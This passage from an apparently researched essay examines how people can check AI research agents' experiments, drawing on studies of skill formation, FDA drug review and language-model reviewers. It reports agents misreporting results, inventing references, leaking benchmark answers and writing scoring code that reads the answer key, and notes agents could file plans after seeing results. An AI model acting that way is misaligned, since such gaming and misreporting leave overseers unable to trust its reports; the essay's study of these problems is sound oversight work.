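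*Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* suggests one explanation, that it may be too late to teach reviewing by the time researchers start doing it. But the training was also short, and some of it gave reviewers little to learn from. In two of the pooled comparisons, it consisted of sending reviewers the editor's ratings of their reviews, which didn't show them which errors they had missed.

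Narrower skills may be easier to teach. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers trained to use an online tool based on a standard checklist for clinical trials were more accurate than journals' usual reviewing process at spotting inadequate reporting. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training from that of the tool, and noticing that a paper omits something is easier than noticing that a result is wrong.

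### Programmers who learned with AI help

Reviewers' courses build on skills people already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people acquire less skill in the first place when AI helps with the work. They gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before, and half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

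The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. These results come from *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research.

The widest gap was on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code and were the part of the quiz closest to checking. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. They think practice explains the gap, since the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, while the typical AI user ran into one.

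What people did with the AI seemed to matter even more than whether they had it.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
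| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Still, the people who left the debugging to the AI learned least, and the seven who fixed their own errors scored about as well as the group without AI.

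In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts the main result and considers it obvious, but objects that half of the AI group spent much of their time retyping the assistant's code by hand, and that without these retypers the AI users were 25% faster. This weakens the finding about speed but not the one about learning, since the retypers scored as low as the people who pasted the code. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which was already an old model at the time.

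Newer tools leave the user less to do, and the effect seems to be at least as large. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users completed more of the task but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Those who accepted the agent's edits automatically tended to understand less. With the agent, novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a supervisor could not have told from the code who understood it.

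The experiment that most closely resembled checking produced a smaller gap. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 people wrote one short program themselves and another with AI. The researchers then planted small errors in both, such as changing a plus to a minus. Participants found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and took 20% less time. People who relied heavily on the AI and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also cite an experiment with 21 people in which AI made no major difference to comprehension.

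All of these experiments measured understanding within hours of a short task, whereas a checker develops judgement over years. Better evidence is scarce, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), because controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and records of how millions of people use AI don't show what they have learned.

### Do experts lose the skill?

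The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes the worry that experts will stop practising and get worse (deskilling) from the worry that novices will never become good ("never-skilling"). The experiments on programmers mostly involve novices, or at least people new to a tool. The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

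In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI in the three months before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

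That study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so the AI may not be the cause. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season or some other change at the clinics may have affected the results. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

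| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was reliably better or worse after the AI period than before it. Both findings may be correct. The Polish doctors alternated between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss of skill may be temporary. Their trial could also have missed a modest change, because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

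The researchers had expected the less experienced doctors to keep the improvement they showed with AI. They found no clear sign of this, even though each doctor had done, on average, about 90 examinations with suspicious spots marked on the screen.

### Bainbridge's irony

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the underlying problem for operators of industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, which tend to be the rare and difficult ones. People used to get their practice from the easy tasks, so they now face the hardest cases less prepared. Bainbridge added that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Today's best checkers of agents' research are like those first operators, since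 nearly all of them learned by running experiments themselves.

The usual reply is that agents also make experience easier to get. A doctoral student might run a few dozen serious experiments, while an agent can show her hundreds. Goedecke argues similarly that someone who learns less from each software task may still learn more overall by doing more of them. If a novice learns 75% as much from an agent's experiment as from her own, she needs only a third more experiments to learn the same amount. If she learns 10% as much, she needs ten times as many, which is still feasible with agents.

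The reply holds only if she finds out which experiments were wrong. When her own code has a bug, she eventually loses a week to it and learns something. If she approves an agent's flawed experiment and nobody discovers the flaw, she learns that results like that are fine, and seeing hundreds more will only make her more confident.

### Ways to get the practice back

Planted flaws give learners the feedback they otherwise lack, because whoever planted the flaws can immediately tell them what they missed. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes that referees calibrate themselves in a similar way, using test manuscripts as part of longer courses. There seems to be no trial of this method with people auditing code and logs, so the case for it rests on the short-lived gains at the *BMJ* and the general value of feedback.

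Beginners may need an easier start. Mathematics teachers sometimes give students worked examples that contain a mistake and ask them to explain it. *Finding and fixing errors in worked examples* (Große and Renkl, 2007) reports that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped students who already knew the subject fairly well. Weaker students did better with only correct solutions, unless the mistakes were pointed out. A sensible course for checkers would therefore begin with sound experiments, move on to experiments with their flaws marked, and only then ask people to find flaws themselves.

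Predicting a result before seeing it takes almost no effort. In *Classroom demonstrations*, Crouch, Fagen and colleagues (2004) compared physics students who watched a demonstration with others who first predicted what would happen. Those who only watched understood the principle hardly better than students who had not seen the demonstration, while those who made a prediction understood it better. A checker who writes down that she expects a gain of between zero and one point will at least be surprised by a gain of 2.5. She will also build a record of how often she is right.

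A learner who reruns a published study has a known result to aim for and makes plenty of her own errors along the way. This exercise comes closest to the old apprenticeship, and it may be the best way to learn what can't be written down. But agents can now rerun many published analyses, and a student who delegates the exercise to one is likely to learn as little as the agent users in the study by Balepur and colleagues. We also lack evidence that rerunning studies makes people better at checking other studies.

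That is one reason for periods of work without AI, which Google DeepMind's essay recommended for young scientists. The endoscopy studies don't show how long or frequent these periods should be, and an experiment that Oertel and colleagues describe suggests they may not always be necessary. People who used an external aid did a task better but remembered less of it afterwards. When they knew a memory test was coming, they remembered almost as much as usual, even though they had to use the aid. A novice who knows she will have to defend an agent's experiment without help may likewise study it properly from the start.

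Training also has to carry over to routine work, where flaws may be rare and therefore easy to miss, as the tools were in Wolfe's luggage pictures. Airports plant fake threats to counter this problem, and laboratory evidence supports a version of that remedy. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback largely solved the problem. People kept up their standards afterwards, when targets were rare again and there was no feedback. A research group could do the same by giving each checker a few flawed reports at the start of the week. It would need a reliable way to withdraw them so that no planted result ended up in a paper.

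### An exercise with twenty experiments

An exercise could combine several of these ideas. The organiser collects 20 experiments by agents that experienced researchers have audited thoroughly, each with its report, code, logs and output files. She plants one serious flaw in ten of them and leaves the other ten alone, without telling the learners how many are flawed. For each experiment, the learner does the following:

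1. She reads only the question and the plan, and writes down the range in which she expects the result to fall.
2. She spends an hour with the report and the files, without AI.
3. She writes down the probability that the main conclusion is unsound. If she suspects a flaw, she says where it is and names the cheapest test that would confirm it.
4. She runs that test.
5. She sees the answer, including the quickest check that would have exposed the flaw.

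One of the flawed experiments could be the one that showed the gain from 62.0% to 64.5%. Suppose the organiser set the program to cut off the baseline's answers after 200 words but allow the new method 400. On 25 questions, the baseline is cut off just before it states the right answer. The report doesn't mention the limit, and every number in it matches the files. A learner who compares the lengths of the two methods' answers will see that many of the baseline's stop at exactly 200 words. Running the baseline again with the longer limit raises its score to 64.5%, and the gain disappears.

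The organiser scores recall and precision first. If ten flaws were planted and a learner raises nine alarms, six of which identify planted flaws, her recall is 6 out of 10 and her precision is 6 out of 9. An alarm doesn't count as a success if she names the wrong flaw, since she would have fixed the wrong thing. When she reports a problem that nobody planted, an expert has to decide whether it is real, because even a thorough audit can miss a real flaw.

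The learner's probabilities show whether she knows how much to trust her own judgement. For each experiment, the organiser takes the difference between her stated probability of a flaw and the truth (1 for flawed, 0 for sound), squares it and averages the results. An answer of 80% scores 0.04 if the experiment is flawed and 0.64 if it is sound. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a learner who averages more than 0.25 would do better to answer 50% every time.

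Ten flaws are enough for practice but too few to grade a learner. At 60% recall, the standard error is about 15 points, so one round can't show whether a learner has improved from 60% to 70%. Averaging over a class of ten learners reduces the standard error to about 5 points at best.

A larger version could test whether such an exercise can replace running experiments. It would randomly assign novices to spend the same number of hours running their own experiments, discussing agents' experiments with experienced colleagues, or doing the exercise. All three groups would then look for kinds of flaw that none of them had practised finding, once at the end of training and again six months later, the interval after which the *BMJ* reviewers had lost their gains. The group that ran experiments should do best if Polanyi was right, but if Collins and Evans are right, the discussion group should do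 about as well.

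## Independent statistical review of drugs as a model

Even a well-trained checker achieves little if she never sees the data or if her employer wants the result to be true. Drug regulators try to solve both problems with rules about who sees what and when. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose own statisticians work from individual patients' data instead of relying on the company's report.

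### Why the agency repeats the company's analysis

A drug company designs its trials, analyses the results and earns money if the trials succeed. It can mislead people without inventing data. Suppose a depression trial records three symptom scales at six visits, and the company's statistician could reasonably handle patients who drop out in two ways. That gives 36 possible comparisons between the drug and a placebo. If she looks at all of them before choosing one, she may well find one that makes the drug look better than it is.

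Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the FDA has traditionally taken to mean two convincing trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour in one trial, and about a 0.06% chance in both of two. But these figures hold only if the company chose its analysis before seeing the data and isn't hiding other trials, and much of the review procedure exists to ensure both.

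### From protocol to decision

1. Before a trial begins, the company sends the FDA its protocol. This names the patients, the doses and the primary outcome, the one measurement that decides whether the trial succeeded. A statistical analysis plan sets out the calculations, including what to do about missing data. The company completes it before anyone reveals which patients got the drug.
2. After the trials, the company submits its reports with data on every patient in a standard format, and the programs that produced the main results.
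3. An FDA statistician recalculates those results. She also tries other reasonable analyses, for instance by assuming that patients who dropped out did worse than the company supposed.
4. Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare the submitted data with the original medical records.
5. The statistician, the doctors and the other specialists write separate reviews. The FDA publishes many of them if it approves the drug.
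6. In difficult cases, the agency asks a committee of outside experts to question both sides in public and vote. The vote is only advice. One committee met in July 2026 to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists.
7. A senior official decides. If the answer is no, the company receives a letter listing the problems. The FDA has begun to publish these letters, but another July issue of *This Week at FDA* reported pressure on it to pause.

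The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new type of drug within ten months of accepting the application, or six months if the drug has priority.

Recalculating the results and inspecting the clinics expose different faults. If a clinic invented patients, the statistician could reproduce every number in the company's report and still be wrong. Inspectors would find no problem at a clinic with perfect records even if the company had switched its primary outcome, so the statistician would have to compare the report with the protocol to catch the switch.

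### Two programmers for one result

Drug companies also check their own numbers before submitting them. For key results, many use double programming. One programmer writes the program for the submission, and another writes her own from the analysis plan and the patient data without looking at the first. A computer then compares the two sets of results. If the results differ, the programmers find out why. If each programmer independently got 5% of the tables wrong, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of them, and their wrong answers would seldom match.

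This independence is limited because both programmers work for the same company and follow the same plan. If the plan makes an unfair comparison, both programs will make it too, and their results will agree. In the flawed experiment from the training exercise, for example, the baseline's answers were cut off at 200 words. A second programmer who independently rescored the saved answers would expose a faulty scoring program, but she would still count 620 correct answers for the baseline because she would be scoring the same shortened answers.

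### Europe asks for less data

European regulators have relied more on companies' calculations. Companies applying to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) currently submit aggregated results, according to ECA Academy's *Interim-Report on EMA's Clinical Study Data Proof-of-Concept Pilot*. The regulators can ask for data on individual patients but don't routinely receive it.

In September 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies volunteer individual patient data, originally for about ten applications. EFSPI's *Submission of individual patient data from clinical trials*, a presentation to industry statisticians, says that the national team assessing the drug, the EMA itself or a contractor could analyse the data. The regulators share any analysis that matters to the decision with the company, which may have to replicate it. In the United States, by contrast, the FDA replicates the company's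 analyses.

Pink Sheet's *EU Pilot On Raw Data Analysis Shows Benefits For Streamlining Medicines Evaluation* reported that early results included fewer questions for companies and greater clarity for regulators. Some of the evidence comes from a survey of the volunteer participants, which can't show how many wrong conclusions the extra data prevented.

The pilot now continues "until further notice", according to Pink Sheet's *EU Pilot On Using Raw Data In Medicines Reviews*. By June 2025 the agency was preparing for possible routine use, as EMA's *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot* (2025) describes. In a later workplan, the EMA and its national partners call the pilot successful. The European Commission has proposed a reform under which companies would submit patient-level data with every initial application.

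### The antidepressant trials that journals left out

The best-known evidence for the American system comes from a comparison of the FDA's files with medical journals. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the agency's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for the matching articles.

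The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), and companies had published all but one of these. Of the other 36, Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published* reports that 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as not positive. A doctor who read every published article would therefore have seen 48 of 51 trials (94%) presented as positive.

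The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. An effect size here is the average difference between drug and placebo divided by the typical variation between patients. In an interview with The Carlat Report, Turner said the overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. Each drug still beat placebo when the researchers counted all the trials, according to Psychiatric News.

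Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) published a follow-up under the same title, covering 30 trials of four newer antidepressants with 13,747 patients. They used a form of double programming themselves, in which separate teams extracted the data and compared the results.

| | 12 older drugs, 74 trials | 4 newer drugs, 30 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that the FDA judged positive | about half | half |
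| Share of the other trials that journals reported in line with the FDA's verdict | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in the FDA's reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The follow-up counts the older trials slightly differently, so 11% is four of 37 instead of three of 36. Reporting improved after journals and US law began to require companies to register trials publicly, but bad publicity and lawsuits may also have contributed. When the researchers included only doses the FDA had clearly approved, the inflation for the newer drugs disappeared.

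Two trials of desvenlafaxine show how a plan made in advance can reveal the effect of a change in method. Neither trial was positive by the FDA's standard. The company published them only as a pair, using a different method of handling dropouts from the one named as primary, and the combined result was significant. Many statisticians prefer the replacement method, but with the primary method the combined effect was 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.28. Without seeing the original results, a reader could not have known how much the significant result depended on the switch.

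Even when reviewers see every trial, they may still have to judge whether a drug works, as they did with vilazodone. The drug succeeded in two trials and failed in five, and the company published none of the five failures. The FDA knew about all seven trials and approved the drug in 2011. A useless drug would have about a 1.2% chance of succeeding in at least two of seven trials, about 19 times its chance of succeeding in two out of two. In the drug's defence, the failed trials mostly tested doses other than the 40 mg that had worked. The FDA had the information to weigh that argument, but doctors who relied on journals didn't know about the failed trials.

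These studies treat the FDA's verdicts as correct, and they don't measure how many mistakes its statisticians find by recalculating. Finding the gap between 94% and 51% required only a complete list of trials and their primary outcomes. Turner and colleagues explain that companies can't hide a trial from the FDA or switch its primary outcome unnoticed, because the agency receives the protocol before the trial starts.

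### Aducanumab: approval against the statisticians' advice

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes a protein called amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two identical trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. When further data were included, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, EMERGE, but 2% faster in the other, ENGAGE.

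Biogen attributed the failure of ENGAGE to too little exposure to the highest dose. It had raised the maximum dose for some patients partway through the trials, and the ENGAGE patients who received the most drug responded much like those in EMERGE, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. The explanation is plausible, but Biogen proposed it after seeing the results. A useless drug has a 4.9% chance of success if only the better of two trials counts, compared with 0.06% if both must succeed.

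The FDA's reviewers disagreed about Aduhelm. BioPharma Dive reported that the clinical and pharmacology teams found the positive trial "exceptionally persuasive" and thought they could explain the other trial's result. Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial, RAPS reported. Sylva Collins, the head of the biostatistics office, also recommended against approval, according to *Aduhelm's journey to approval was riddled with objections* in Becker's Hospital Review. In November 2020, the outside experts voted almost unanimously against the drug.

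The FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021. Three of the outside experts resigned, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA Officials Ignored Scientific Concerns When Approving an Alzheimer’s Drug*. The agency had used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a substitute measure that should predict a benefit, in this case the loss of amyloid. Janet Woodcock, then the acting commissioner, called the evidence "very, very solid" and pointed out that the committee had not voted on accelerated approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’*.

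That defence is correct but incomplete. Biogen designed its trials to test whether patients declined more slowly, and the statisticians had answered that question. The agency then based its decision on a different one. A company that changed its primary outcome that late would have had trouble convincing the agency.

The advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the FDA's close collaboration with Biogen, including a briefing document they wrote together for the committee, had compromised the independence of the neurology office's senior staff and clinical reviewers. However, documents released by House Oversight Democrats list Massie among those attending the joint project's first meeting in July 2019, and he still dissented. One difference is that the statisticians belonged to a separate office, whose director backed him. Another is training, since statisticians tend to be more suspicious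 of explanations invented after the fact, but a single case can't show how much each difference mattered.

The FDA published the dissent, so doctors and insurers could read a detailed argument against the drug. In 2022, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. The drug's price and the risk of brain swelling also counted against it. In December 2021, the EMA's experts, who don't routinely recalculate results, had recommended refusing the drug. The FDA had access to the data and skilled statisticians, but these were not enough to make its decision the more cautious one.

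### Fewer reviewers, more AI

The American model depends on having enough reviewers. The FDA's drug centre employed 6,044 people in October 2024 and 4,888 at the end of 2025, a drop of 19%, according to the FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)*. The figures don't show how many were statisticians. A consultant said the remaining staff of the drug and biologics centres would have to become 20% more productive to do the same work (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). In November 2026 the agency still had over 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

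Reviews have suffered less than these numbers suggest. In a post titled *Federal Service*, former FDA commissioner Califf (2026) observes that the agency still meets most of its review deadlines. The damage is in less visible work, such as inspections, monitoring drugs already on sale and advising companies while they plan their trials. Inspections are the step that compares the data with the original records, and their decline would be easy to overlook in a count of finished reviews.

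The FDA has adopted AI quickly. In 2025 it introduced Elsa, a tool based on a language model, and by December more than 70% of staff were using it, according to the agency. That month the FDA added agents for more complex tasks, including pre-market reviews and "review validation". According to the agency, a new version of Elsa followed in May 2026, along with a platform that combines more than 40 data sources.

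Some reviewers complained that early versions of Elsa invented studies. Usage figures don't show whether reviewers catch more or fewer errors with AI. In the AI Replication Games, teams with an older version of ChatGPT caught fewer major errors. The FDA's leadership also keeps changing. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) described uncertainty after the commissioner and the chief AI officer left. The agency appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI in September (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*), but in December it again had only an acting commissioner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

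### What could transfer to AI research

Reviewers should be able to get the data more easily than they can for drugs. A research agent's code, logs and output files are already on a computer, and a reviewer can rerun a small experiment the same afternoon, whereas nobody can quickly rerun a trial with hundreds of patients. AI companies may not want outsiders to see their code, but drug companies give the FDA their trade secrets because confidentiality rules protect those secrets and the companies can't sell the drug otherwise.

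Requiring a plan in advance is harder to enforce for AI-run experiments than for drug trials. A company can't easily give hundreds of people an experimental drug in secret, but an agent can run an experiment forty times overnight and file its plan after seeing the results. A dated plan therefore proves little unless a system that the agent can't edit also records every run. The software that allocates computing time is the obvious place to keep this record, since no experiment can run without it. Alternatively, the reviewer could withhold the test questions until the agent has filed its plan.

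A rule set in advance also stops people from choosing the answer they like, but it can't fix a poor measurement. When METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it had a standard rule for counting cheating but still didn't consider the result robust.

Many of an agent's experiments have no fixed endpoint, because the agent is exploring and decides what to measure as it goes. The drug model can still apply, since most drug research is exploratory too. Companies test huge numbers of compounds in dishes and animals, and the FDA re-analyses hardly any of those experiments. It concentrates on a few large trials at the end. An AI laboratory could likewise let its agents explore freely, reserve the full procedure for results it is about to act on, and spot-check the thousands of others.

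Suppose the laboratory wants to use the new training method, with its gain from 62.0% to 64.5%, in its next large model. It could first write down that it will run each method with ten seeds, give both the same tuning and answer length, and adopt the new one only if the average gain on 1,000 unseen questions is reliably above one percentage point. Someone outside the project would hold the questions and calculate the result. This might take days, which is slow for an agent but much faster than a ten-month drug review.

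Nobody issues licences for training methods, so the checker would have no legal authority. The project's managers could overrule her, as the FDA's leaders overruled Massie. Releasing an AI model is more like putting a drug on sale, because it is a single decision that affects the public and often follows a set of safety tests. But where the law requires no outside approval, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it can.

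Most people who check agents' work would be employed by the organisation that produced it. The FDA isn't financially independent of the companies it reviews either. Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026) puts industry fees at about $3.6 billion of the agency's $7.1 billion budget. The FDA also negotiates the terms of its drug-fee programme with the industry, and finished the latest round in May, according to Al-Faruque's *This Week at FDA* (2026). This gives companies some influence over deadlines and priorities. But a company can't choose or dismiss the FDA statistician who reviews its drug, or decide what she may see, and paying the fee doesn't entitle it to approval.

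An AI company could give its own checkers some of that protection. They could report to someone who doesn't run the project, choose for themselves which results to examine, and file a written opinion that stays attached to the result even if managers overrule it. Without these rules, internal checking probably works best on errors that the company also wants to find, such as a misattributed number or a faulty scoring program. Double programming works because the company wants to find the errors it catches. Internal checking is probably less reliable for a weak baseline or an exaggerated conclusion, because the company may lose something it wants if a checker finds one.

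AI safety testing has adopted parts of the drug review model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. That October, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR largely agreed with the report's conclusion but criticised some of the argument. The companies' tests of each other and METR's review took place by agreement, so either company could have refused access.

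For research results, the proposal closest to drug review is the refutation requirement that Fa and Culjak want journals to adopt. It would give reviewers a runnable copy of the analysis, but the author could still have chosen that analysis after seeing the data. No one seems to have tried the whole drug-review procedure, with a plan filed in advance and an outsider recalculating the result, on agents' experiments.

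## Language-model reviewers as help and hazard

Most research groups don't have enough people to recalculate agents' results, so many are asking language models to review the work. How well this goes depends on what the model is allowed to see and do.

In the flawed experiment from the training exercise, the program cut off the baseline's answers at 200 words but allowed the new method 400. A model that reads only the report (text-only review) might ask whether both methods had the same limit, but it could just as easily ask that about a sound experiment. A model that can also inspect the artifacts can find both limits in the code. A model that can run tests can give the baseline the 400-word limit and see the baseline's score rise to 64.5%.

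### Reviewing only the text

ResearchArena, the experiment behind *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested text-only review on 117 papers. Three agents wrote them, each making three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that is given only the manuscript, scored every paper from 0 to 10. It also scored 200 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025.

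Papers by Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 5.45 from the automated reviewer, and the human submissions averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's 32% acceptance rate. However, the automated reviewer's scores barely separated good human papers from bad ones. Accepted papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points in the scores from the conference's own reviewers. That contrast is partly circular, because the conference reviewers' scores helped decide which papers got in. Still, the researchers read the automated reviews and judged that 52% of those on rejected papers amounted to a recommendation to accept.

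The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. One laboratory founded a journal, whose agent referees wrote 1,408 reviews for less than four cents each. Maier reports in a commentary on the preprint that the journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation.

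An objection to a disclosed limitation may be valid, but it doesn't help an editor find the misleading papers. If 40% of submissions are flawed, a submission these referees object to still has only a 42% chance of being flawed. Sixteen pairs are too few for precise rates, but in another check, all 21 set-ups for text-only judging failed a simple test involving text with its words scrambled.

These failures cast doubt on one of the preprint's more flattering results. Two Gemini models, reading only the text, rated 202 agent studies about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour than matched human preprints. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents do rigorous research, though they still need human guidance. But a model that reads only the text can't check whether anyone ran the careful controls a paper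 describes.

### Reading the code and logs

In ResearchArena, the three agents also reviewed every paper, with access to its code, logs and results. Two of the researchers then compared each paper with its files. The table combines the findings from both checks.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, text only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
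| Papers that misreport results or settings | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The text-only reviewer scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's, although Claude Code's were six times as likely to contain misreported results or settings. Codex avoided misreporting partly by running narrow experiments and calling them pilots. The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference. All three agents ran on models from early 2026, and the best agents now misreport far less.

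The drop in scores is weaker evidence for the value of access than it seems, because the reviewers changed too. Kimi Code gave papers an average score of 5.7 and Codex gave them 2.9, a much larger difference than any of the drops. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, Claude Code's papers would have averaged 6.2, higher than in the text-only review. Luo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the same model the same projects with and without logs and code. Having the logs and code raised its accuracy from 51% to 74%.

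Access to the files greatly changed some papers' scores. Kimi Code's highest text-only score was 5.3, for a paper on privacy. All three reviewers with file access gave that paper zero, the score their instructions reserved for fabricated or trivial work.

But a reviewer with the files can still let a problem pass. A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed results on 87 benchmarks when the files supported only 20. The review instructions called for automatic rejection when a paper didn't match its results, yet the compiler paper averaged 5.33, one of that agent's highest scores.

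The agents' journal had better luck with code. When its referees paused because the laboratory had run out of credit, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious problem in each:

- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
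- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

According to Maier, less than two minutes after the editor gave a warning, a different agent rechecked a study it had submitted, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

### Turning criticisms into tests

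A guest editor at the same journal turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the agents deposited. Maier reports that 77 of the 156 major criticisms (49%) and 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%) overturned the headline conclusion.

The referees were more useful than their record on the 16 pairs suggests, since about half of their major criticisms exposed a decisive problem. But nobody knew which half until the editor ran the scripts. An editor who acted on every major criticism and ignored the minor ones would have been wrong about 79 of the major ones and missed 24 of the 101 criticisms that mattered.

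The 49% is a share of criticisms rather than papers, and several criticisms may concern the same paper. The scripts could also have been wrong or unfair.

Someone also has to interpret the result of each test, and the agents did this poorly. When their audits recalculated headline numbers from saved files, every number matched. Yet of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. The journal's reviewers evidently knew what overclaiming was, since they flagged it in about three-quarters of submissions. But an author who expects that objection to almost every paper may stop taking it seriously.

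A human expert caught a similar mistake in one of the two agent papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original research question, called this "a huge leap".

### What happens when people use model reviewers

The best-known early experiment is by McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in the code and recorded each one, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code by hand, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece.

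CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the contractors did, but it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often. McAleese and colleagues found a trade-off between recall and precision. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them produced reviews about as complete as the model's, with fewer invented bugs, though still more than in reviews by people working alone.

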